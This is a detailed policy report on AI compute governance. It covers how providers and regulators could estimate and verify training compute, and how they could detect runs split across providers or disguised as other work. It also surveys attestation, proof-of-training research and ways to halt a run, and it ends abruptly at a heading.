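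Even if the weights are safe, a sensor could reveal something about a model's design or when its developer is training. A slow meter on the main power supply would still show when a large training run started and stopped and how long each step took. Competitors could learn roughly as much from these readings as from the provider's billing records.

Inspectors can reduce the risk by collecting less data. Gargiulo and Kulp found that their classifier was still about 95 percent accurate when they cut the sampling rate from ten million samples a second to about 38,000. A regulator could cap the sensor at the lower rate in its design, so that nobody could raise it later. Gargiulo and Kulp's recordings are public, so other researchers could test how much a thief could learn at each rate.

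Baker and colleagues propose that inspectors read the data only on site and under the operator's supervision, as nuclear inspectors do. The operator could also take apart a random sample of the sensors to check for hidden functions. These measures would protect the operator's own secrets, but a cloud customer would have to rely on the provider to carry them out properly.

Searching electricity records for hidden chips raises a privacy problem, because it means examining the usage of people and businesses who have done nothing wrong. The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, sued over the searches in Sacramento. Parshall notes that US law gives commercial customers less protection than households. Even the smallest site in the study uses far more power than a home, so a search could exclude residential meters and miss very little.

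## Can a provider prove how much computing was used?

A detector can show that a customer is training a model without showing how large the run is, and most of the proposed rules depend on size. Providers can already estimate total computing use from their billing records. A count cryptographically signed by the chips would be stronger evidence, because nobody would have to trust the provider's calculation. A rule about a single training run also requires proof that the run a developer has described accounts for all of that computing, leaving none for another run.

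### One run, two estimates

Suppose a customer rents 20,000 chips for 90 days. Each has a peak speed of 10^15 FLOP per second, about the same as an H100 in 16-bit arithmetic. At full speed the whole time, they would perform

20,000 × 10^15 × 7.78 million seconds ≈ 1.56 × 10^26 FLOP

No customer gets that much, because chips spend a lot of time waiting for data and for each other. Erben, Negele and colleagues (2025), in *Training Compute Thresholds*, a study for the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, put typical utilization for language models at 20 to 60 percent. At 40 percent, the total is

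1.56 × 10^26 × 0.4 ≈ 6.2 × 10^25 FLOP

The developer can get the same figure from the model. If it has 400 billion weights and the developer trains it on 26 trillion tokens, the total is

6 × (4 × 10^11) × (2.6 × 10^13) ≈ 6.2 × 10^25 FLOP

The developer therefore knows that the run stayed below 10^26 operations, the threshold in several US proposals, but the provider can't tell this from the bill. The bill doesn't show whether the customer used 16-bit or 8-bit arithmetic. In 16-bit arithmetic, the run would cross the threshold at 64 percent utilization, a little above the usual range. In 8-bit arithmetic, where the chips are twice as fast, it would cross at 32 percent.

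A bill is better evidence that a customer stayed below a computing threshold than that they crossed it. For example, a customer who rented 5,000 of these chips for 90 days could not have performed 10^26 FLOP on them, even in 8-bit arithmetic at full speed.

### Checking one estimate against the other

Erben and colleagues suggest that developers report both estimates, and that regulators treat a difference of more than tenfold as evidence of a false report. For 23 models with enough published information, the two estimates differed by a factor of about 1.4. The model-based formula is simple but fairly accurate. For Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, it gives 3.8 × 10^25 operations, about 6 percent less than a detailed calculation that includes the extra work on long texts.

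Near a threshold, though, even modest errors matter. Erben and colleagues say the two methods can disagree by up to a factor of 2, so one could give 6.2 × 10^25 for a run and the other 1.2 × 10^26. They would combine the estimates with the harmonic mean, which favors the lower one. For estimates of 6 × 10^25 and 1.2 × 10^26, the harmonic mean is 8 × 10^25, while the ordinary average is 9 × 10^25. A developer could lower the result considerably by understating just one estimate.

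A close match between the estimates may also mean very little, because developers usually calculate utilization from the number of tokens they process:

utilization = (6 × N × tokens per second) ÷ (number of chips × peak speed)

If a developer puts this figure into the hardware formula, the number of chips and their peak speed cancel out, leaving 6 × N × D. The two estimates then match exactly, even if the developer has lied about the model's size.

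For the comparison to be meaningful, the provider needs its own measure of utilization. The "GPU utilization" figure in monitoring tools is not suitable, because it usually shows the share of time the chip was running any program at all. It can be close to 100 percent while the chip does arithmetic at 40 percent of its peak speed. Counters that record operations by number format would be much better. Erben and colleagues also suggest a third estimate based on energy use, which a provider could make from its own power readings.

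### What belongs in the total

Even perfect measurements would not settle how large a run was, because people disagree about which operations to count.

Erben and colleagues would count every operation equally, whatever its number format, because models trained with the same number of FLOP perform about equally well in 16-bit and 32-bit arithmetic. But they make an odd exception for models that store each weight in about one bit, suggesting that the 6 in the formula could fall to 0.16. They derived this figure from the energy the operations use, not from how many there are. Under that rule, a developer of such a model could do almost 38 times as much training before reaching the same threshold.

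They would count only the computing that contributed to the finished model, whereas a provider's total also includes failed experiments. If that total is two to four times the final run, the range Egan and Heim give, the customer's total in the example would be between 1.2 × 10^26 and 2.5 × 10^26, although no model had crossed 10^26. Interruptions make much less difference. When a chip fails, the run resumes from its last checkpoint and repeats some work, which the hardware formula includes and the model formula doesn't. Erben and colleagues cite an estimate that failures about every three hours lowered utilization by only 1 percent when Meta trained Llama 3.

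Computing use is harder to estimate when workloads share a chip. If a chip is training a model in 16-bit arithmetic while running inference in 8-bit, its utilization reading doesn't show how much of the work belongs to each. Erben and colleagues would assume that all the work used the faster 8-bit format, which could double the estimate for the training.

Reinforcement learning and synthetic data raise a similar problem. Both involve generating output with a model, which looks like inference to a provider. In reinforcement learning, a model's attempts at a task depend on its current weights, so Erben and colleagues count the computing that generates them. They exclude the computing used to generate training text with another model, because developers can reuse that text elsewhere. The EU's AI Act, however, mentions synthetic data generation among the activities that should count.

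A provider is therefore much better placed to certify how much computing a customer used over a period than how much went into a particular model. A rule that relied on providers would be simpler if it used customers' totals to decide which developers to question, and left those developers to explain how much went into each model.

### What current chips can sign

An attestation is a statement about a machine, signed with a key held in its hardware. NVIDIA builds a secret key into each H100 chip. When the chip starts, it checks that its firmware carries a valid signature, and it can then use its key to sign a report on its identity, firmware and security settings. The recipient can check the report against NVIDIA's records to confirm that the chip is genuine and is running approved firmware.

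The report describes the state of the chip, not the work it has done, so it doesn't include a FLOP total. The H100's counters record operations, but Ansari notes that firmware can access them and that NVIDIA designed them for debugging, not to resist tampering.

Attestation is part of a set of protections called confidential computing. The customer's program runs in a protected environment that the provider's own software can't read, and the machine encrypts data moving between the processor and the GPU. Before sending any data, the customer asks for an attestation to confirm that the protections are on. These protections are useful to a developer who worries that a provider's staff might steal its model.

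Confidential computing also limits what the provider can observe. The GPU driver runs inside the protected environment, so the provider can't use it to collect readings such as those in Rahman and Tajdari's experiment. When all the H100's protections are active, NVIDIA also disables the performance counters, because an attacker could use them to learn about the protected work. The provider still has its billing records and can measure power draw and network traffic volume.

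Confidential computing could eventually make up for this loss. A small accounting program could run alongside the training in the protected environment and count its operations. The attestation would show that the customer had not altered the program, so a regulator could trust the total without seeing the model. NVIDIA would first have to give such a program access to counters that outsiders couldn't read. Ansari lists a signed limit on training compute among the things protected environments might one day verify, but rates it as still needing research.

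Producing and checking a report takes very little time, so attestation by itself barely affects speed. Encryption slows work more, depending on how much data leaves the chip. Work that stays mostly in a GPU's own memory loses little speed, but training on many GPUs loses more because they exchange gradients at every step. Each percentage point of lost speed would add about $1.7 million to a $164 million run. Ansari, relying on an earlier paper, says that NVIDIA's protections don't yet cover jobs on several GPUs. That is probably out of date, since NVIDIA designed its newer Blackwell chips to encrypt traffic between GPUs too, but protecting 20,000 chips is a much larger task than protecting one server.

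Researchers also published physical attacks in 2025 that defeated protections of this kind on current hardware. Ansari notes that designers of confidential computing generally treat sophisticated physical attacks as out of scope. A customer who rents chips remotely can't open the server, so an attestation is fairly good evidence if the provider is honest. But a developer with its own data center has the physical access needed to carry out such an attack.

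An attestation also covers only the chips that produce it. A developer could submit accurate reports from 20,000 chips while training on 5,000 others, so a regulator would need a reliable list of all the developer's chips.

### Shavit's weight snapshots

In *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?*, Shavit (2023) proposed a different kind of evidence, based on the model's weights. At random moments, firmware on each chip would briefly pause computation and save a copy of the weights held in that chip's memory. It would also calculate a hash of the copy, a short code that changes if anyone alters the data, and store it where the operator can't change it. The operator would keep the full copy.

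The operator would also keep a transcript of every training run, containing the settings, the training data in order and regular checkpoints. Inspectors would choose chips at random, collect their hashes and ask for the transcript of the run that produced each snapshot.

Repeating a whole run would take as much computing as the original, so the inspectors would repeat only short segments. They would load one checkpoint, train on the data that the transcript lists next, and check whether the result was close to the following checkpoint. They would do this in an isolated data center that both sides trusted, so that the inspectors never saw the model or data. If the transcript was genuine, they could calculate the run's total compute from the number of weights and tokens it contains.

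Inspectors don't have to visit every chip, because finding one that took part in a forbidden run is enough. In one of Shavit's examples, the limit is 1.27 × 10^26 FLOP and the operator owns 100,000 H100s. A run of that size, spread over a year at full speed, would use about 4,030 of them, or 4 percent. If each chip saves a snapshot every ten days on average, it has a 95 percent chance of saving at least one in a 30-day inspection period. The chance that n inspections catch the run is then about

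1 − (1 − 0.0403 × 0.95)^n

This reaches 90 percent after about 60 inspections a year. For a limit of about 10^25 FLOP, inspectors would need to examine 771 chips a year. The calculation covers runs of at least twice the limit, because a snapshot taken before a run reaches the limit doesn't prove that anyone broke the rule.

Shavit also considered monitoring the whole world for runs of 10^25 FLOP. With ten million chips, each three times as fast as an H100, this would take about 232,000 chip inspections a year. If each inspector checked 1,000 chips a year, that would require 232 inspectors, somewhat fewer than the International Atomic Energy Agency had in 2021.

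The hardest problem is that an operator might fake the transcript, inventing a harmless training history that seems to lead to the same weights. Other researchers had already fooled earlier versions of the replay test. Shavit suggested making operators record a hash of the data and settings before training begins, when they can't yet know which weights a snapshot will capture. This works poorly for reinforcement learning because much of the data is generated during the run, and developers use reinforcement learning far more than they did in 2023.

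An operator might also report one long run as several short ones. Shavit would prevent this by requiring every run to begin from random weights that inspectors can regenerate. But developers often continue training an existing model, so they would need to link each transcript to the earlier ones and add up the computing used.

The scheme's checkpoints can also take up terabytes each, and when one chip pauses, it may hold up all the others in the run. Shavit did not measure the overhead, but thought operators would accept 1 percent much more readily than 20 percent. The firmware has to find the weights in memory, which is difficult because every program arranges its memory differently. Since the firmware can't reliably tell training from other work, Shavit would exempt some chips at first, which would leave inspectors with no evidence about those chips.

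### What researchers have built since

Replaying a segment of training rarely gives exactly the same weights. Computers round after each addition, so adding the same numbers in a different order can change the last digits, and different chips add in different orders. According to *SciCheck* (2026), a few training steps from a recorded checkpoint are reproducible apart from these rounding differences. A checker can therefore accept small mismatches, but a dishonest developer might hide small changes among them.

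For *OPEN-1B* (2026), Donaghy, Wilcox and colleagues at the company Gensyn eliminated the mismatches by writing software that always adds numbers in the same order and rounds them identically on NVIDIA GPUs, ordinary processors and Apple chips. They used it to train a model with 1.6 billion weights and published the data, the code and a checkpoint from every 100 steps. Anyone can repeat a step on a single machine and get exactly the same result. Repeating the whole run on one machine is impractical, so the Gensyn team wants many volunteers to check different steps. The fixed order slows the software. Few developers of leading models would publish their data, but a regulator could use the same software in a closed data center.

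Liu and Sharma (2026), in *Training Witnesses*, built a system that signs a record of every training step. Each record contains a compact fingerprint of the weights before and after the step, along with a hash of the data. The system picks about 1 percent of the steps at random and repeats them while training continues. If each repetition catches any cheating in that step, the chance of catching a developer who cheats in k steps is

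1 − 0.99^k

or about 63 percent for 100 steps and 95 percent for 300. Liu and Sharma tested models with 100 million to 2 billion weights. At the largest size, training took up to 19 percent longer and used up to 11 percent more memory, which at the same rate would add about $31 million to a $164 million run.

Liu and Sharma designed their system to make research papers more trustworthy, so they assume that the developer can't forge or modify the program that signs the records, even though it runs on the developer's own machine. That may be reasonable for a researcher submitting a result to a public leaderboard, but it is much riskier for a company hiding a run worth more than $100 million. *Towards TEE-Certified DP* (2026) presents a design for older GPUs that have no protections of their own, and its security has a stronger basis. A protected environment repeats a random selection of the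 GPU's training steps, tracks small mismatches so they can't build up unnoticed, and certifies the finished model if everything is within limits.

A zero-knowledge proof could in theory remove the need for both replay and trusted hardware. It proves mathematically that someone did a calculation correctly and reveals nothing else about it. *OVIG* (2026) describes current versions as needing a lot of computation and being difficult to use for large models. Liu and Sharma cite a system that takes just under a second to prove one training step for a model with 10 million weights. If the time grew in proportion to the number of weights, one step for a model with a trillion weights would take about a day, and a large run can have a million steps. These limits may be easing, since Liu and Sharma also cite a June 2026 paper by Peigné, Nguyen and Wang that, according to its title, shows zero-knowledge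 verification is possible for frontier training.

### Computing left unexplained

A flawless record of one run doesn't rule out another run on the same chips. In the example, the chips could have performed 1.56 × 10^26 FLOP at full speed, and the declared run used 6.2 × 10^25. Most of the difference probably comes from chips waiting. But if the chips could really achieve 60 percent utilization, the operator could have done another 3.1 × 10^25 FLOP of hidden work, three times the EU's threshold.

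Inspectors could limit how much undeclared work an operator can hide by timing a replay of the declared work. If the declared work alone takes as long as the operator reported, the chips had little time for anything else. However, a small trusted data center can't reproduce the network delays of 20,000 chips. Scher and Thiergart also call computing infrastructure that rival states both trust "a tall order".

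A meter inside each chip would help more, because it would count the operations the chip performed. If the meters in the example added up to 6.5 × 10^25 FLOP, only 3 × 10^24 would be unexplained, less than a third of the EU's threshold. Inspectors would still need the training code to interpret the reading, because many programs save memory by recalculating intermediate results. This can add another 2 × N operations per token, so an honestly reported run could register a third more than 6 × N × D.

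Ansari compares three designs for such a meter. One spreads thousands of small security blocks across the chip, each with an allowance that falls as the chip works. Ten thousand blocks of 40,000 transistors each would use only half a percent of an H100's 80 billion transistors. But Ansari doubts that 40,000 is enough once designers add protection against attackers who extract secrets by measuring power draw.

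Another design puts a separate processor in a tamper-proof enclosure, where it monitors everything that enters and leaves the AI chip. The enclosure is easier to protect than thousands of exposed blocks, but anyone who broke into it would defeat the whole meter. Ansari found no published figures on how much this design would slow the chip.

Adapting the counters that chips already have is the cheapest option, but also the easiest to cheat. Ansari would use these counters for domestic rules, where providers are likely to cooperate, and reserve the enclosed processor for international agreements.

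### Ansari's readiness ratings

Ansari rated 20 ways of overseeing AI through hardware, based on research published up to early 2026. A method rated "currently deployable" has products or working prototypes. A "near-term" method needs engineering but no fundamental research, and one that "requires R&D" is plausible but has no working prototype. The lowest rating, "speculative", is for ideas with no clear route to a working system. Where sources disagreed, Ansari chose the more cautious rating.

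| Method | Ansari's rating, April 2026 |
|---|---|
| Billing records and other data that providers already collect | Currently deployable |
| Attestation using existing commercial protections | Near-term |
| Attestation that could resist a state with physical access | Requires R&D |
| Signed statements about a workload from a protected environment | Requires R&D |
| Proof of training from transcripts and replay | Requires R&D |
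| On-chip metering | Requires R&D |

The rating for proof of training already looks a little low, because the systems published in September 2026 by Liu and Sharma and by Gensyn are working prototypes. However, they handle models hundreds of times smaller than one with a trillion weights, and they don't address an operator who hides a second run.

Ansari cites an estimate by Aarne and colleagues that leading chip companies would need 18 months to 4 years to develop on-chip metering. It would take about another 4 years for enough of the new chips to come into use. If the companies had started in April 2026, meters would become widespread between late 2031 and spring 2034. Until then, developers could keep training with the chips they already had.

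Adding equipment to existing chips might be faster. Scher and Thiergart thought in 2024 that engineers could probably design and test one version of the separate processor in less than two years, then fit it to chips already in use. Someone would still have to install it on every server and make sure operators didn't remove it.

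## Can a customer escape notice by splitting a run?

However accurately each provider counts FLOP, a developer could try to evade a compute threshold by dividing one training run among accounts, providers or periods so that no part crosses it. This is run splitting, known in the literature as compute structuring. Bankers use the word "structuring" for a similar practice. US banks must report cash deposits of more than $10,000, so people with money to hide sometimes make several smaller deposits instead, which is a crime even if the money came from an honest business.

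A developer can split a run in sequence or in parallel. To split it in sequence, the developer trains for a while, saves a checkpoint, and continues from it under another account or with another provider. This requires almost no change to the training program. To split it in parallel, the developer has several groups of chips train copies of the same model at once, each group under a different account. The groups have to exchange updates to keep the copies in sync, which produces traffic that a provider might notice.

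### Adding up the parts

Suppose a developer rents 38,000 H100s from each of three providers in turn, for 36 days at a time. At 34 percent utilization, each job uses about 4 × 10^25 FLOP.

| Provider | Days | FLOP in this job | Total so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1–36 | 4 × 10^25 | 4 × 10^25 |
| B | 37–72 | 4 × 10^25 | 8 × 10^25 |
| C | 73–108 | 4 × 10^25 | 1.2 × 10^26 |

No provider sees half of a 10^26 threshold, so none would send the first warning, which Egan and Heim proposed setting at 50 percent. Someone with all three records would see the total pass 10^26 on day 90.

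*Detecting Compute Structuring in AI Governance is Likely Feasible* (Seferis and Fist, 2026) proposes a method for joining such records. Each provider first screens its own jobs. It asks the customer what each job is for and counts the job as training if the customer says so. Otherwise, the provider compares three figures with set limits: the job's total compute, its speed in FLOP per second, and the bandwidth between servers. A job over all three limits counts as training, and a job over one or two counts as "potentially training". The limit on total compute is low, around 10^24 FLOP, because a small job may be part of a large run.

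The second step covers all of one customer's jobs that might be training. It adds up the computation from jobs that follow one another, from jobs that run at the same time and exchange more than a set amount of data, and from combinations of both. If the total passes the legal threshold, or the combined speed passes its own limit, an inspector investigates the customer. Seferis and Fist would set the speed limit so that anyone below it would need three or four years to train a leading model, which would be outdated by then.

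In the example, the method would add up the three jobs and flag the customer. If the developer instead rented about 12,700 chips from each provider for the same 108 days, the totals would be the same, but the method would add them up only if it found the groups of chips exchanging data.

Seferis and Fist presented the paper at AAAI, a large AI conference. They reasoned through the ways a customer might split a run, but did not test their method on real or simulated jobs. Nobody therefore knows how often it would flag customers who have not split a run, though the limits they propose suggest it could be very often. A run of 10^26 FLOP spread over three years needs an average speed of about 10^18 FLOP per second, which is the full speed of roughly 1,000 H100s. Exceeding this speed is enough to trigger an inspection, so a customer who rented slightly more than 1,000 H100s for a single day would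 be flagged after using less than a thousandth of 10^26 FLOP. Requiring a high total as well as a high speed would avoid flagging such customers.

The method also counts chips at their theoretical full speed, so each of the three jobs would come to about 1.2 × 10^26 operations and cross the threshold alone. This makes splitting harder, but it also flags any customer who spends about $56 million on H100s, at $2 per chip-hour, for work that might be training. Seferis and Fist accept false alarms because they expect few companies to be able to pay for a leading model. They are right about leading models, but plenty of companies could exceed these limits by running a busy chatbot or training a series of smaller models.

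### Disguising the parts

A customer might also try to disguise each part as something other than training. Seferis and Fist argue that this can't defeat the screening because disguise is "additive", meaning that a customer can add fake activity to a run but can't reduce the computing, speed or bandwidth it needs. Rahman and Tajdari disagree. They write that the defense against run splitting "collapses" if customers can pass training off as other work. In their experiment, some disguises escaped the existing classifier 94 percent of the time.

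The disagreement is partly about which step a disguise has to get past. The first step relies on the customer's order (the type and number of chips, the rental time and the network). Someone who rents 38,000 H100s can't make the order look smaller by changing what the chips do. The disguises that Gargiulo and Kulp tested also slowed training, so a customer who used them would have to order more chip-hours.

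But the screening can't distinguish a training run from a large inference service. An inspector has to do that afterward, probably with a classifier, and a developer who disguised training well enough as inference could escape notice. If the inspector mistook one of the three jobs in the example for inference, the remaining total would be 8 × 10^25, and the developer would appear to have followed the rule.

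### Which providers would have to report?

The method assumes that fewer than ten providers can host a leading training run, which is doubtful in late 2026. Amazon, Microsoft, Google, Oracle and CoreWeave all rent out very large clusters, and newer specialist providers and the big Chinese cloud companies probably bring the number to ten or more.

Far more companies could host part of a run. Seferis and Fist think a developer would accept at most about 18 months of training. Over that time, a job of 4 × 10^25 FLOP needs about 2,500 H100s. The Jakarta data center that INF Tech arranged to use has the equivalent of more than 5,000 H100s, and it belongs to a telecommunications company that few people would call a leading AI provider. A job at the screening limit of 10^24 FLOP would need about 380 H100s for 90 days.

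Smaller providers can also combine sites. In October 2026, WhiteFibre began selling access to a single GPU cluster spread over two data centers 83 kilometers apart, according to *WhiteFibre launches cross-data-centre AI supercluster* (Lagonsin, 2026).

Seferis and Fist say the exact number of providers is not significant. They are right about the arithmetic, since a computer can add up reports from 50 companies as easily as from eight. However, a developer could hide part of a run with any provider that does not report, or on chips it owns. For example, it could do 4 × 10^25 FLOP in its own data center and rent the rest, so developers would have to report their own use too.

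The method also depends on knowing who the customer is, because it searches one customer's jobs at a time. If the developer in the example rented through three companies with no recorded common owner, the jobs would appear to come from three customers with one job each. Seferis and Fist rely on details that providers already collect, which often don't reveal a company's owners. The method has no other way to connect jobs that the developer ran in sequence. Jobs run in parallel exchange data, but the method as written looks for that exchange only among jobs it already attributes to the same customer.

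### Training with less communication

In ordinary training, all the groups of chips exchange gradients at every step. Low-communication training lets each group work alone for many steps before it sends anything. In the best-known method, DiLoCo, each group starts from the same weights and trains on its own share of the data for H steps. The groups then compare where they ended up:

change in one group = starting weights − that group's weights after H steps

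The groups average these changes, update the starting weights with the result, and continue from the new weights. They send 1/H as much data as exchanging gradients at every step would require, and they can compress that data.

In *Distributed and Decentralised Training*, Kryś, Sharma and Egan (2025) report that distributed training methods often reduce communication by a factor of 500. They conclude that splitting a run in parallel has become much more feasible, although they are unsure how likely anyone is to try it. A provider might still notice how much data a customer sends and to which internet addresses, but they think this will be difficult unless providers share information. They also say that work on customer checks and monitoring is not keeping up.

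Seferis and Fist discuss this problem, but the experiments they cite used models with at most a billion weights. They doubted that the technique would scale, and thought that even a 1,000-fold reduction in traffic would leave enough to detect. Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues have since used it to train a model with 72 billion weights on 1.1 trillion tokens over ordinary internet connections (*Covenant-72B*, 2026). In March 2026 they called it the largest run of its kind. Up to 20 participants contributed at a time, each with at least eight of NVIDIA's B200 chips. They alternated between 20 minutes of training and about 70 seconds of exchanging updates, so the chips were computing 94.5 percent of the time.

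The groups in that run exchanged data once every 30 steps and compressed it more than 146-fold, which cut the total by a factor of about 4,400 compared with sending full gradients at every step. For a model with a trillion weights and a million training steps, each group would ordinarily have to send about 4 million terabytes. A 4,400-fold reduction would bring that down to about 900 terabytes, or roughly one gigabit per second over 90 days. A customer with thousands of chips could easily move that much for other reasons, such as copying in video to train on, so a data limit low enough to catch the split run would also catch many ordinary customers.

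Seferis and Fist also expected the exchanges to occur at regular intervals and so form a recognizable pattern. In INTELLECT-1, a training run for a model with 10 billion weights, the groups exchanged updates only once every 38 minutes, and Kryś and colleagues think that developers could probably blur the pattern. The pattern may also become less regular without any attempt to hide it. Google's *Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training* (2026) describes a method for keeping a run going when some of the chips fail, in which groups send parts of the model in the background and don't wait for one another.

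They also argued that a training run normally exchanges no data with the outside world, so any such traffic would be suspicious. But companies now train across several sites for ordinary reasons, such as a shortage of power at any one site. NVIDIA trained a model with 340 billion weights in two data centers about 1,000 kilometers apart, at over 96 percent of the speed it reached at a single site. Google DeepMind (2026) trained a model with 12 billion weights across four US regions, using connections of 2 to 5 gigabits per second.

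Splitting a run across sites also complicates the November 2026 export rule, which counts data centers together only if they are networked to share resources and work as one. The Bureau of Industry and Security may have to decide whether two sites that exchange updates every 20 minutes meet that description.

Some low-communication training doesn't involve a provider at all. Kryś and colleagues use "distributed" for training that one company coordinates across several sites, and "decentralised" for training on chips that many people contribute, with nobody in charge. Avraham, Shevchenko and colleagues (2026) came close to decentralised training in *Agora*. Over 40 days, 330 contributed machines, mostly with consumer GPUs, trained a model with 8.6 billion weights at 63 percent of the efficiency of a conventional H100 cluster. Each contributor held only part of the model. Reports from cloud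 providers would not cover a GPU in someone's home.

These runs are still small. Covenant-72B took about 4.8 × 10^23 FLOP, about 1/200 of 10^26, and the model performed about as well as Meta's Llama 2 70B from 2023. Avraham and colleagues used about 2.6 × 10^22 FLOP. Low-communication training also doesn't reduce the computing a model needs, so Kryś and colleagues expect the companies with the most chips to stay ahead.

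### Tracking chips, money and people

In *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?*, Rahman (2026) simulated training dispersed over many small sites and concluded that it could exceed every existing or proposed compute threshold, though at a higher cost than training in one place. The simulation extrapolates well beyond the largest real run, so its exact figures are uncertain above 10^26 FLOP.

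Rahman has little faith in monitoring internet traffic, because most of it is encrypted and its volume can look ordinary. A cloud provider can learn somewhat more from traffic than an internet company can, since it knows which of its machines are sending the data and how many chips the customer rents. Even so, Rahman's main recommendations don't depend on monitoring traffic.

One countermeasure is a registry of AI chips, whose owners would have to report when they acquire, transfer or scrap a chip. Dispersed training is less efficient than training in one place, so it takes more chips, which makes a registry that covers most chips harder to avoid. Chips could also help confirm their location. A server at a known place sends the chip a query and times the reply, and because no signal travels faster than light, the delay limits how far away the chip can be. Most chips in use can't do this yet,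 and older, unregistered chips could remain useful for years. Rahman rates a registry with location checks as highly effective against private developers and moderately effective against governments.

Spreading a run over more chips would not help against the weight snapshots that Shavit proposed either. If total chip-time stays the same, so does the expected number of snapshots, and Shavit proved that dividing them among more chips can't reduce an inspector's chance of finding one in a random sample. But the proof applies only to chips the inspector can sample, so the snapshot method also needs a registry.

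Financial records are another source of evidence. A company that secretly assembles a very large amount of computing has to pay for chips, buildings and staff, and investigators could trace those payments much as they trace laundered money. Rahman suggests auditing organizations suspected of hiding such purchases. For rented chips, investigators could compare providers' invoices with a developer's accounts, which might reveal that one source is funding three apparently unrelated customers.

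Dispersed training also involves more people, because every site needs someone to install and repair the machines, and any of them could report the operation. The US Securities and Exchange Commission pays whistleblowers 10 to 30 percent of the penalties their reports lead to. The Stop Stealing Our Chips Act, which the Senate had passed by May 2026, would offer similar rewards for reporting violations of chip export controls. Rahman wants a program that also covers unauthorized training runs. It needs no new hardware, so it could start immediately, but a US program would do little to reach people who work for a foreign government.

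Rahman also proposes requiring registration of any cluster with more memory than 16 H100s have (1,280 gigabytes). Existing and proposed rules define a cluster by speed. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's draft treaty, for example, would exempt clusters no faster than 16 H100s. Memory matters because each group of chips usually has to hold a full copy of the model, which limits the size of model it can train. Rahman estimates that adding the memory threshold would raise the cost of secretly training a 10^25 FLOP model by about half and require about five times as many sites for a model of the same quality. Each additional site gives inspectors, neighbors and employees another chance to notice something.

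A cluster above the memory limit only has to register, so the burden on other users should be small. The limit matters mostly for small sites that a developer owns. It would do little to help detect a customer who splits a run among a few large cloud providers, since those providers would be registered anyway. Detecting that customer would require someone to combine the providers' records.

### A shared reporting system

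Heim and colleagues expected that a single provider could fairly easily detect a run split over several of its own data centers, because it holds all the records. To detect runs split across providers, they wanted a technical system that would let providers exchange information without exposing customers' secrets or breaking antitrust law. They warned that if training runs keep growing quickly, each may involve more providers, which would make the records harder to combine.

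Providers could compare customer lists in pairs, using private set intersection. But ten providers form 45 pairs and 30 providers form 435, and finding a shared customer doesn't by itself reveal that customer's total compute use. Having every provider report to one government office would be simpler. Competitors wouldn't see each other's customers, which should reduce the antitrust problem. Seferis and Fist suggest using customer codes in place of legal names, so that a leaked report would reveal less. Someone would still have to ensure that every provider gave the same customer the same code.

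The office would need a common record of chips and dates, along with the customer's stated purpose and ultimate parent company. To help it catch runs split in parallel, providers would also have to record how much data large customers sent to other sites, and where. Participants in Covenant-72B exchanged updates through a commercial online storage service, so the office could not assume that groups training the same model would connect to each other directly.

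Reports would also have to arrive during the run. In the example, the run crosses 10^26 FLOP on day 90, so a quarterly report might come too late. Monthly reports would show about two-thirds of the threshold by day 60. The office would have to keep the reports for at least three or four years, because the speed limit in Seferis and Fist's method is meant to catch runs almost that long. Under a two-year retention limit like the one in Commerce's January 2024 proposal, the office might delete the record of the first part of a run before the developer finished the last part.

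The data would fit easily in an ordinary database. At full speed, an H100 job reaches the screening limit of 10^24 FLOP after about 278,000 chip-hours, so a provider with 500,000 H100s could run at most about 16,000 such jobs a year. Most of the cost would come from setting up the reports, establishing who owns each customer and investigating those the method flags.

Providers would pay for the reporting and probably pass most of the cost on to customers. The cost hardly matters to a customer using nearly 10^26 FLOP, but catching the parts of a split run requires reports on jobs a hundred times smaller. At $2 per chip-hour, a job at the screening limit brings in about $560,000, little more than half of the $1 million set-up cost that one company reported to the Internet Infrastructure Coalition. The expense would be hardest on small providers, but exempting them would let customers hide parts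 of a run with them. A government could reduce small providers' costs by supplying the reporting software and doing the ownership checks itself.

The government would also have to pay for the office and its investigators. Working out whether three large jobs were parts of one training run would probably cost much more than the roughly $800 per notification that Commerce expected to spend under its 2024 proposal. Honest customers would also lose staff time and might face delays whenever the method flagged them by mistake.

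Seferis and Fist think the main obstacle is political, because the US, the EU and China would have to agree on a common procedure. They suggest that providers might start exchanging information voluntarily before such an agreement. A US office could begin with US companies, including their data centers abroad. But if provider C in the example were a foreign company outside the system, the office would see only 8 × 10^25 FLOP.

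## Can a provider stop a training run?

Cloud providers already stop customers' machines for unpaid bills and hardware faults, so Heim and colleagues thought the remaining work was mostly legal. Governments would have to set rules on who may use computing at a large scale, create a formal channel for sending orders to providers, and settle which decisions belong to officials and which to companies. California's vetoed SB 1047 would have required providers to be able to shut down a customer's machines, but it left most of those questions open. Even with such rules in place, a developer can often continue a halted run elsewhere.

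### From refusing an order to cutting the power

The times below are rough estimates of how long each step takes once someone has decided on it.

| Method | Who can do it now | Time | What else it disrupts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refuse new capacity | Any provider | Immediate for new orders, but current rentals continue | The customer's other plans |
| Halt the job | The provider, by canceling the job or stopping the machines | Seconds to minutes | Other work on the same machines |
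| Close the account | Any provider | Minutes to block logins, longer to shut everything down | All the customer's services, including websites and storage |
| Cut the network | Whoever runs the switches | Seconds to minutes | Everything the customer runs on that cluster |
| Cut the power | The provider, or whoever runs the building | Seconds | Unsaved work, and other customers if the whole building loses power |

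Refusing capacity is the cheapest method because it interrupts nothing. Heim and colleagues suggest that a provider withhold a very large cluster until the developer proves it has notified the government or obtained approval. But if a customer has already reserved 20,000 chips for 90 days, refusing its next order does not stop its current run.

A provider could also slow a run while someone investigates. It could take away some of the customer's chips or, on servers whose management controller allows it, lower each chip's power limit.

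Stopping a training run is technically routine for a provider. AWS sells spare capacity at a discount on the condition that it can reclaim the machines with two minutes' notice. In ordinary training, the chips wait for one another's gradients at every step, so stopping even a few servers stalls the whole run.

The provider's own software may restart a stopped job, though. CoreWeave advertises that it automatically replaces unhealthy servers during customers' training runs and that its software then triggers a recovery so the job can continue. A provider with such a system would have to switch off automatic recovery for the halted job.

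Closing an account affects much more than training. A large company may keep its website, customer database and chatbot with the same provider, so it makes sense to suspend only the services used for training. Cutting the network is more selective and also prevents the customer from copying the model out. The machines stay on and keep the contents of their memory, so a mistaken network cut is easier to reverse than a mistaken power cut.

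### OpenAI's 35-second halt

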